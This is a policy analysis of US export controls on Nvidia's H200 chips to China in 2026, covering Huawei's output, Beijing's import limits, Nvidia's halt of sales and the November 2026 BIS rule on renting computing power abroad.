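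Other simplifications favoured Huawei. McGuire used advertised speeds, although DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100. If the Ascends are weaker in practice than advertised, H200s would displace less of China's computing power than the table shows. He also left out smaller Chinese chipmakers, but they add little. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to fewer than 80,000 H200s.

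The greater problem is that McGuire compares Huawei with Nvidia, whereas displacement depends on Huawei's output compared with Chinese demand. Huawei could make 4 percent as much as Nvidia and still satisfy China, if China wanted very little. He argues that Huawei doesn't meet Chinese demand, since Nvidia can barely meet American demand and Huawei makes a small fraction as much. The inference is reasonable, and Huawei's statement in autumn 2026 that it could not fill its orders supports it.

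### Whether each H200 costs Americans more than China gains

The Institute for Progress, which objected that Chinese orders use up scarce supply, estimated that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each new H200.

The argument depends on the chips' memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight. The memory in 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the B200s that were not made would have had 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s that China received. For Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, which gets even more computing power from each stack, the figure is nearly 2.6.

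This can happen only if the chips share an input, the input is scarce, and American customers are next in line for it. The Institute for Progress found strong evidence for all three conditions in 2026. The three main HBM suppliers had sold their whole output for the year, and TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could make. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so most of the freed capacity would go there.

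The ratio of 1.7 is an upper limit because it assumes that HBM suppliers can't make any more HBM3e and that memory is what limits B200 production. It also applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and the Institute for Progress found little public evidence that American customers wanted to buy them. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But demand to rent these chips was rising, and some American firms might have bought the stock at the price for Chinese buyers, which was below the usual online price.

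Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, argued that there was no trade-off because the H200 and Vera Rubin have separate supply chains. He also noted that the 25 percent duty gives Nvidia a reason to prefer American customers even without instruction from Washington.

Howell is right that the finished parts are not interchangeable, but many of the same machines can make both. TSMC says that its nearby process nodes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and that it converts older lines to 3 nanometres, the node for Vera Rubin, when demand shifts. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80 percent of the HBM market, each use one process to make the memory dies for both HBM3e and HBM4, the newer type in Vera Rubin. In early March 2026, while Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to admit its H200s, it reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin. That would be hard to do if the two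 chips had separate supply chains. Shifting capacity takes time, as the Institute for Progress accepts, so a short production run of H200s for China would reduce Rubin output only slightly. But it could reduce Blackwell output almost immediately, because Blackwell chips use the same memory stacks as the H200.

The effect on American customers depends on the number of chips. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China. At the full rate of 1.7, these displaced the equivalent of 425,000 H200s for American customers, under 2 percent of Nvidia's output for the year. To supply McGuire's 3 million, Nvidia would have had to use up the 700,000 in stock and make 2.3 million more, displacing up to 3.9 million H200s' worth of better chips, or about 17 percent of its output.

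This is a problem especially for the demand-side argument. Only very large sales could take orders away from Huawei, and in 2026 such sales would have left American AI companies with fewer chips. If strictly applied, BIS's condition on American supply would have ruled them out. But BIS did not say how officials should decide whether an export diverts capacity, and Nvidia resumed production of the H200 later in March.

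### How the sales ended

BIS had licensed almost 900,000 H200s by July, when Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Sales rose in the autumn. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. If the sales were all H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 chips, with a tenth of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. At the same price, the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales or the number is too high.

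These sales were too small to test whether American chips can slow Huawei, which nearly doubled its output in 2026.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November, left the licensed chips out of the company's sales forecast and gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier after press reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over possible chip smuggling. News reports said US intelligence suspected the former executive of spying for China. Beijing denies this, and Huang says he never gave her confidential information.

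Nvidia itself decided to halt the sales. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in the policy of allowing H200 sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Nvidia had several possible motives. Washington had become much more suspicious of its dealings with China, and the company formed a board committee on national security and export controls on the day it announced the halt. It also stood to lose few sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress told investors that orders for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips exceeded what Nvidia could supply, so it could use any freed capacity elsewhere.

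Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, much as he had argued in 2025, and that it should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. By then there was no public sign that Nvidia had resumed H200 shipments to China.

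## China's own limits on buying American chips

The Chinese government had been keeping out most of Nvidia's H200 chips for months before Nvidia halted shipments in November 2026. This is a problem for the demand-side argument, which assumes that Chinese firms choose their own chips and will switch from Huawei if the US lets them buy better ones. A Chinese firm needs permission from both governments to buy an H200, so the stricter government limits how many arrive.

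### Self-sufficiency before the controls

Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips years before Washington restricted sales to Huawei. It set up its main chip fund in 2014 and adopted Made in China 2025 the year after. According to CSIS, the goal was for Chinese makers to supply 70 percent of the chips China used by the end of 2025, and the state has spent about $150 billion on the effort. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, quotes Chinese plans from 2015 onwards to show that American policy did not start the effort.

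The dates support FDD's account, but the plan did not work well. Chinese chips made up only about 30 percent of domestic consumption in 2025. CSIS says officials had pressed Chinese firms for decades to buy local chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. Beijing would probably have favoured Huawei whatever Washington did, but it could not count on Alibaba to go along.

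The Chinese government later gave firmer orders. CSIS reports that in 2024 the industry ministry told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

### Pressure against Nvidia in 2025

In July 2025, the month Nvidia said it could sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors", hidden features that might let outsiders track or disable a chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of Chinese official commentary for CSET, describes state media warnings that foreign chips were too risky for critical systems.

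In August, Chinese officials asked state-owned and private firms to explain any decision to buy Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia stopped making the H20, although it had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them.

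In September the regulator went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and to cancel their orders. The order covered one chip and a group of large companies, though ITIF describes it as a ban on Nvidia products. A day before the order, China's market regulator had accused Nvidia of breaking the country's anti-monopoly law.

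Beijing has also restricted which chips data centres may install. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says that state-funded data centres may not use foreign AI chips. *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (Counterpoint Research, 2025) says that regulators reportedly barred ByteDance from using more Nvidia chips in new data centres, and that state procurement lists favour Huawei and Cambricon. These restrictions apply regardless of the American chips' quality.

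### How few H200s Beijing let in

After Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings about whether to accept the chips. One proposal would have required firms to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Early in 2026, Wang and Delach write, Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the firms did not order them. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had shipped. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

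The same article mentions Chinese fears of tampering, partly because the chips had to pass through the United States.

Beijing relented a little in July. Companies could apply for H200s if they said how many they needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first confirmed batches followed in August. The number of chips shrank at each stage:

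| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked Washington for licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Washington granted licences in those months | 879,000 |
| Beijing considered admitting, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large internet firms had obtained, by November | about 10,000 each |

The first two figures include AMD's equivalent chip and come from congressional data in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The last is from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report that also described the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. Some more chips came in through intermediaries.

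For most of 2026, Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's. If the US had licensed all 3.4 million chips, Huawei's orders would probably have been about the same.

### Three readings

Beijing may be reserving the market for Chinese chipmakers, bargaining for better American chips, or rationing imports so that they cover only what Chinese makers cannot supply. Each reading predicts something different:

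| Reading | Chips Beijing would refuse | When it would admit more |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving the market | Those that compete with Chinese chips, even during a shortage | When Chinese makers no longer need protection |
| Bargaining | Those worse than the ones it hopes to get | When Washington makes a better offer |
| Rationing | Those that Chinese makers can already supply | When the shortage at home gets worse |

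McGuire thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. China was so short of chips, he reasoned, that any American chip would help. The only other explanation he saw was that Beijing did not understand how little its own chipmakers could produce. Analysts quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China's US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025) agreed that Beijing might want leverage in trade talks, but warned against assuming that was its only motive.

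The H200 has since weakened McGuire's reading, because Beijing kept nearly all of those chips out too. Beijing relaxed its limits in July even though Washington had not improved its offer. The H200 was reportedly not a main topic at the Trump–Xi summit in May either. In November, a reporter asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced American chips, and the Foreign Ministry said only that its position was already clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwell chips, which Trump has suggested China might get in a few years, but that is hard to disprove because Beijing could always be waiting for a better chip.

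The July rules look like rationing. According to a Korean report (서, *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*), companies could use H200s only to train models and were to run finished models on Chinese chips first. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. The timing also fits rationing, since computing power was short and an American crackdown on smuggling through Southeast Asia had reduced the black-market supply.

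The rules also allowed H200s to process only publicly available data. Neither rationing nor protecting domestic chipmakers explains that restriction, which suggests that China's fear of backdoors was at least partly sincere.

**Reserving the market.** Beijing evidently accepted a severe shortage to keep American chips out. If it were only rationing them, it would have admitted enough to fill the gap. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, while 600,000 H200s sat across the border. James cites an unconfirmed transcript in which DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000.

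Beijing told the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers, but said they could use them in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026). Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026) notes that ByteDance and Tencent had no data centres there. An H200 that ByteDance ran in Hong Kong would replace a Huawei chip just as one in Shenzhen would, so this arrangement protects Huawei mainly while the H200s stay unused. The stock in Hong Kong may also serve as a reserve that Beijing could quickly let into the mainland if the shortage became intolerable.

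The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that Beijing was mainly reserving the market for Chinese chipmakers, while allowing a small number of American chips for training. Rationing explains which uses Beijing allowed, but not why it allowed so few chips. Bargaining explains the least, though Beijing would presumably accept a better offer.

The training-only rule may have been looser in practice, since a Chinese analyst told Global Times that companies planning to use the H200 to run models would have to revise their plans after Nvidia's halt. A more important test will be whether Beijing lets in the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia workstation card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, mainly to run models, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card performs about as well as the RTX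 Pro 6000D, and regulators made the companies cancel their orders for that card in 2025. If Beijing lets the new cards in, it is protecting Huawei less strictly than its treatment of the H200 suggests. The effect would still be limited in the short run, because Nvidia told its partners that they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for.

### What Beijing's choices mean for American sales

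Chinese officials seem to believe much of the demand-side argument. Wang and Delach cite an interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. Lutnick hoped selling the H20 would do the same. Other official commentary argued that Chinese chipmakers needed customers and practice, and that Nvidia's presence would make both harder to get.

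Chinese officials could be wrong that American chips hurt Huawei, but they will still try to block the sales that American officials expect to hurt it. Huawei's chips already run models reasonably well, so American chips bought for that purpose might take its orders, and Beijing reserves that work for Chinese chips. It allows American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest and an American chip is least likely to replace one. As far as Beijing can enforce this division, American companies can sell China only the chips that harm Huawei least.

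### How much of the market Chinese makers have

The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese chips would make up 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from about 95 percent to zero. If both were right, the other half of the market would have to come from AMD, smuggled chips, older stock and less advanced Nvidia products. The two figures probably cover different markets, and Huang had an interest in making the loss sound total.

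Market share is also a poor guide to how much Chinese makers produce. Suppose they sell 3 units and China imports 7, so their share is 30 percent. If imports fall to 3, their share rises to 50 percent even though they produce no more than before. Some of the rise in their share since 2022 therefore reflects American and Chinese limits on imports.

Chinese chipmakers have grown as well. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, enough for the largest share of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese makers have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips. Still, Nvidia's finance chief had valued the Chinese market at nearly $50 billion, about four times Huawei's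 expected 2026 revenue.

### When lost customers would begin to matter

American chip sales can take orders from Huawei once Chinese makers can supply nearly everything Chinese buyers want. If Chinese makers met half of demand in 2026, as TrendForce's market-share figure might suggest, their output would have to grow about 41 percent a year faster than demand to meet all of it in 2028. If demand doubled every year, their output would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

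The real gap is probably wider, because market share leaves out chips that buyers wanted but could not get. Companies asked Washington for licences for 3.4 million chips. Adding Huawei's output, equal to about 880,000 H200s, puts demand at 4.3 million, of which Huawei could meet a fifth. To catch up by 2028, its output would have to grow 2.2 times as fast as demand in each of the two years. The 3.4 million figure may be inflated, because applicants are not obliged to buy and several distributors may have applied for the same customer. But if it is roughly right, demand in 2026 was high enough for China to absorb McGuire's 3 million H200s without Huawei losing a sale.

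A surplus by 2028 seems most plausible for dies. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity, and thinks SMIC is on track to meet a large Chinese demand for them. American Affairs gives an upper limit of 3 million AI dies a year, citing a calculation that assumes 100,000 wafers with 30 working dies each. But it also expects Chinese factories to be able to process nearly 100,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, so the limit would be far higher if AI chips got a larger share of that capacity.

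Epoch AI expects memory supply to limit Huawei's chip output until about 2028, so a surplus of dies would not mean a surplus of finished chips. Chinese memory makers may improve faster than Epoch AI expects, and an AI slump could cut demand. But a general surplus by 2028 would require both plentiful memory and slower growth in demand.

China could have a surplus of chips for running models while its firms are still short of chips for training. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which is suited to running models, doesn't need the scarcest memory, so Huawei could make more of them if it got more dies. If it made more than it could sell, American chips for running models would begin to take sales from Huawei, but American chips for training would not.

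Beijing would also have more reason to keep those American chips out, since it could no longer say that Chinese firms needed them. The demand-side argument therefore depends on Beijing allowing the imports just when they begin to hurt its own chipmakers. Beijing might do so if Nvidia's chips were much cheaper to run, or if Washington offered something valuable in return. This is unlikely, given that in 2026 Beijing kept out chips it badly needed.

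### Whether the controls made companies willing

Supporters of the demand-side argument can reply that Beijing's orders worked only because the American controls had changed companies' minds. CSIS argues that companies that feared losing their foreign suppliers had their own reason to buy what Beijing wanted them to buy. Hsu adds in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground*, written for the Hudson Institute, that companies now value a reliable supply more than a somewhat better chip.

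This reply is strongest for chipmaking machines and ordinary chips, where Chinese suppliers have gained customers since the controls began. It is weaker for AI chips. In 2026 Chinese firms sought millions of Nvidia chips, ordered millions of workstation cards as substitutes, and paid triple the old price for H200 servers. They would not have done that if they had come to prefer Chinese chips. They are more willing than before to buy some Huawei chips as insurance, but Beijing still has to stop them from buying American ones.

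A better version of the reply is that the American controls made refusing American chips less harmful to China. When Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market, shutting it out would have left Chinese AI firms with hardly any new chips. By 2025 the controls had already taken away Nvidia's best chips, Huawei had grown, and the chips Beijing was refusing were weakened versions. But in 2026 Beijing refused most of the far better chips it was offered, even though this badly hurt its own AI companies. Washington could increase that harm by offering still better chips, but if Beijing accepted them, China would gain the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it.

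## The November 2026 rule on computing power rented abroad

While Beijing was keeping most H200s out of mainland China, Chinese firms kept using American chips by renting them abroad. By November 2026 overseas data centres supplied about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Beijing evidently tolerated this, so ending it was up to Washington, and BIS moved to do so on 16 November.

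### How renting became a way round the controls

Renting abroad suits the training of models, because no user is waiting for an answer and distance matters little.

Chinese firms were renting restricted chips soon after the first China-wide rules. The Chinese AI company iFlytek rented time on Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly state whether this covered a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm only rented time on. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

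In May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on renting chips. According to Mondaq, the guidance treated training a model for a Chinese company on rented chips as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, but did not forbid it in itself. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the rule also created an opening for Chinese companies to obtain chips through their own subsidiaries abroad. BIS closed that opening on 31 May 2026 by confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered such subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

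The rental deals had become very large by then. ServerNews' *Tencent*, a Russian trade report that draws on The Register, describes two that involved Tencent. In December 2025, the Japanese cloud company Datasection was reportedly going to supply Tencent with tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. In October 2026, Tencent was said to have rented 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, which dropped the deal in November.

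Smuggled chips add to the computing power available to China, and the same companies may be involved in both smuggling chips and renting out computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling, rents out computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether servers that passed through Malaysia went somewhere other than their declared destination.

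Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, MU, SKHY, AVGO*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips were in China in violation of US law. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. A million H100s, or 750,000 of the faster Blackwells, would have more computing power than all the chips Huawei made in 2026. This is one analyst's claim about several years of smuggling, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

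The Indian Express also reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. But a Blackwell does the same arithmetic in Malaysia as in Shenzhen, so the patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

### What the rule requires

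Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to equip any foreign data centre that they know gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

National Law Review calculates that the limit equals 758 of Nvidia's H100s or H200s, or 334 of its B200s. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so three firms renting 300 H100s each would exceed it. If Tencent's deal with Oracle was for H100s, it was more than 130 times the limit.

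BIS also adds up computing power across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, including over digital links. A Chinese firm could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be enough to run finished models for many users, but training one large model requires thousands of chips working together, and connecting the sites would probably make them linked. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than inference.

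Sellers must collect the data centre's checks on its clients, including whether the clients have Chinese owners. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Operators also need a licence to give Chinese customers more computing power than the limit allows, even on chips already installed, because this counts as a new transfer. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

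BIS reviews applications case by case and does not presume denial. It reviewed H200 applications the same way and licensed almost 900,000 chips in six months. The rule could therefore end most large rentals or allow many of them, depending on how officials apply it.

**Licences for five countries.** A supplier also needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS considers chips more likely to reach China through these countries than through others, and it can add more. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. WilmerHale points out that the limit on renting has no exception for American operators. An American cloud company can equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one to rent ByteDance a thousand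 of the H100s there.

The rental limit does not apply to computing power that a Chinese company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as online shops and video apps do. The system must do nothing else and can't generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could presumably keep using rented Nvidia chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, but could not train a chatbot on the same chips.

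**Data centres in the United States.** The rule covers exports, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power inside the United States, where the chips have not been exported. The Institute for Security and Technology says a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would bring some of this access under export controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

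The unpassed bill also raises doubts about the rule's legal basis. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to control remote access without one. BIS now claims that power under existing law. It also maintains that a licence has been required since 2023 where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This position surprised companies that had relied on BIS's earlier advice, and some of them may challenge the rule in court.

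### The government's reason

The one purpose BIS (2026) gave in its announcement was to ensure that the existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

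The announcement's reasoning is supply-side. It does not mention Huawei, or the possibility that Chinese firms will turn to Huawei for computing power they used to rent in Malaysia. National Law Review's (2026) summary of the rule reports no such consideration either. For the five countries, officials are to weigh American security and foreign policy, the strength of each country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS. The list does not include the effect on Chinese chipmakers.

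The rule also affects Chinese chip designers. BIS already presumed that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless the foundry making it could show otherwise. The new rule removes two ways of showing that a chip is not restricted when its designer is Chinese, which makes it harder for a company like Sophgo to order dies from TSMC and pass them to Huawei, as happened before 2025. Huawei may therefore gain customers through one part of the rule and lose a source of dies through another.

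The restriction on renting is hard to reconcile with the reasons officials gave for selling the H20 and H200. They wanted Chinese developers to keep using CUDA, which developers use whether they buy Nvidia chips or rent them in Malaysia. Renting also gave Washington more leverage than selling, since it can order a cloud provider to cut off a customer but can't switch off a chip in Shenzhen. And Beijing had left the rental market open while blocking most H200 imports. If the main aim were to keep Chinese developers on American technology, rentals would have worked better than sales.

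However, Washington kept its policy of licensing H200 sales even after Nvidia halted them. This inconsistency may have arisen partly because different officials made the two decisions. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a statement WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, said the scandal around Huang drove the rule. If he is right, we can infer little from the rule's timing about whether officials had changed their minds on Huawei.

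### What each argument predicts

The rule can leave Chinese AI firms with less computing power, as the supply-side argument predicts, and also bring Huawei more orders and money, as the demand-side argument predicts. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expected both effects. He told Pak (2026), for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that the rule would slow innovation at Chinese AI firms and was "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who now had the whole Chinese market.

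In the displacement model, rented chips count as imports. Because Huawei is sold out, removing them should only lengthen its queue and raise its prices in the short run. If the 30 percent estimate is right and all of that rented computing power disappeared, Chinese firms would need 43 percent more computing power at home to replace it.

The demand-side argument is mainly about later years, when Huawei and its suppliers could use the extra money to expand capacity. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers could begin to catch up with demand in 2027, because they have had four years to develop substitutes for the tools they lost. If they do, orders from the former renters will begin to increase chip output. But losing computing power can delay a model within months, while a chip factory takes years to build and equip. Evidence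 from 2027 will therefore tend to favour the supply-side argument, even if the demand-side argument proves right by 2030.

These are some signs to watch:

| What to measure | Position before the rule | What the supply-side argument expects | What the demand-side argument expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power available to Chinese AI firms | About 30 percent rented abroad | Total growth slows, and chips at home do not fill the gap | Growth slows at first, then recovers with Chinese chips |
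| Time between new versions of leading Chinese models | Varies by company | Lengthens and stays longer | Lengthens, then shortens |
| Huawei's AI chip revenue | $12 billion expected for 2026 | Rises through higher prices more than higher volume | Rises, and spending on capacity rises with it |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below | SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 | Stays near the forecast, because machines limit it | Passes the forecast |
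| Models that Chinese firms train on Chinese chips | Few among the leading models | Remain few, or lag further behind | Become common |

SMIC's capacity is the most useful of these because the two arguments lead to the most clearly different predictions about it. Huawei's output was rising quickly before the rule, so further growth is evidence of the rule's effect only if it exceeds what forecasters already expected. Even then, state money or better access to foreign machines could be the cause.

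The rule's effect on computing power will be harder to measure. Nvidia's halt and the investigations into smuggling began to restrict Chinese firms at about the same time as the rule, so nobody will be able to attribute a shortage in 2027 to the rule alone. Smuggling might also increase if renting becomes harder, which would hide part of the effect. Malaysia may provide some of the missing data. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

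### First reactions

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that he expected the company's next AI model to take longer. He also said that the rule would speed up the development of Chinese chips and that Chinese companies would rely on them in the long run. Lau was speaking to investors, and the Chinese government promotes domestic chips, so he had reason to say this whether or not he believed it. His admission of a delay is better evidence because it did not benefit the company.

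Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said its cloud business mainly runs finished models and can do so on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips. The rule therefore gives Tencent little reason to order more Huawei chips for that work. New orders would have to be for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest. A rise in Tencent's spending would not prove that the rule had led to such orders, because its capital expenditure had already reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year.

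Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. This is a problem for the demand-side prediction, which assumes that Chinese firms will spend on Chinese chips the money they no longer spend on American ones. They may not spend some of it at all while good chips are unavailable. There were also signs that rental capacity was shrinking. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two companies that build Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. This all happened within days of the rule and could reverse once BIS begins granting licences.

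China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" on 17 November and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* adds that the ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Beijing objects to most American controls, so the protest alone is weak evidence that the rule hurts China. Still, it fits the view that Beijing wanted to protect Huawei at home while Chinese AI firms trained models on American chips abroad, a combination the rule makes harder to maintain.

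The US-China trade truce is due to expire in January 2027, the same month that public comments on the rule close. Either could lead to changes. On 3 December the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney described the rule in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) without mentioning any amendment.

President Trump suggested a different kind of change while in Shenzhen for a summit that same week in November. He told Fox News that in "two years or three years" he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, because American firms would have something better by then, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He was comparing Blackwell with Nvidia's future chips and did not mention what Huawei might be able to make, so his test is neither how much computing power China would gain nor how many orders Huawei would lose. Congress may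 decide first, as the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill.

The remark could also weaken the effect that the rule should have under the demand-side argument. A Chinese firm that expects to buy Blackwells in 2028 has less reason to pay for a move to Huawei's software. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he may not be in office to keep the promise, and Chinese firms remember Washington's reversals over the H20.
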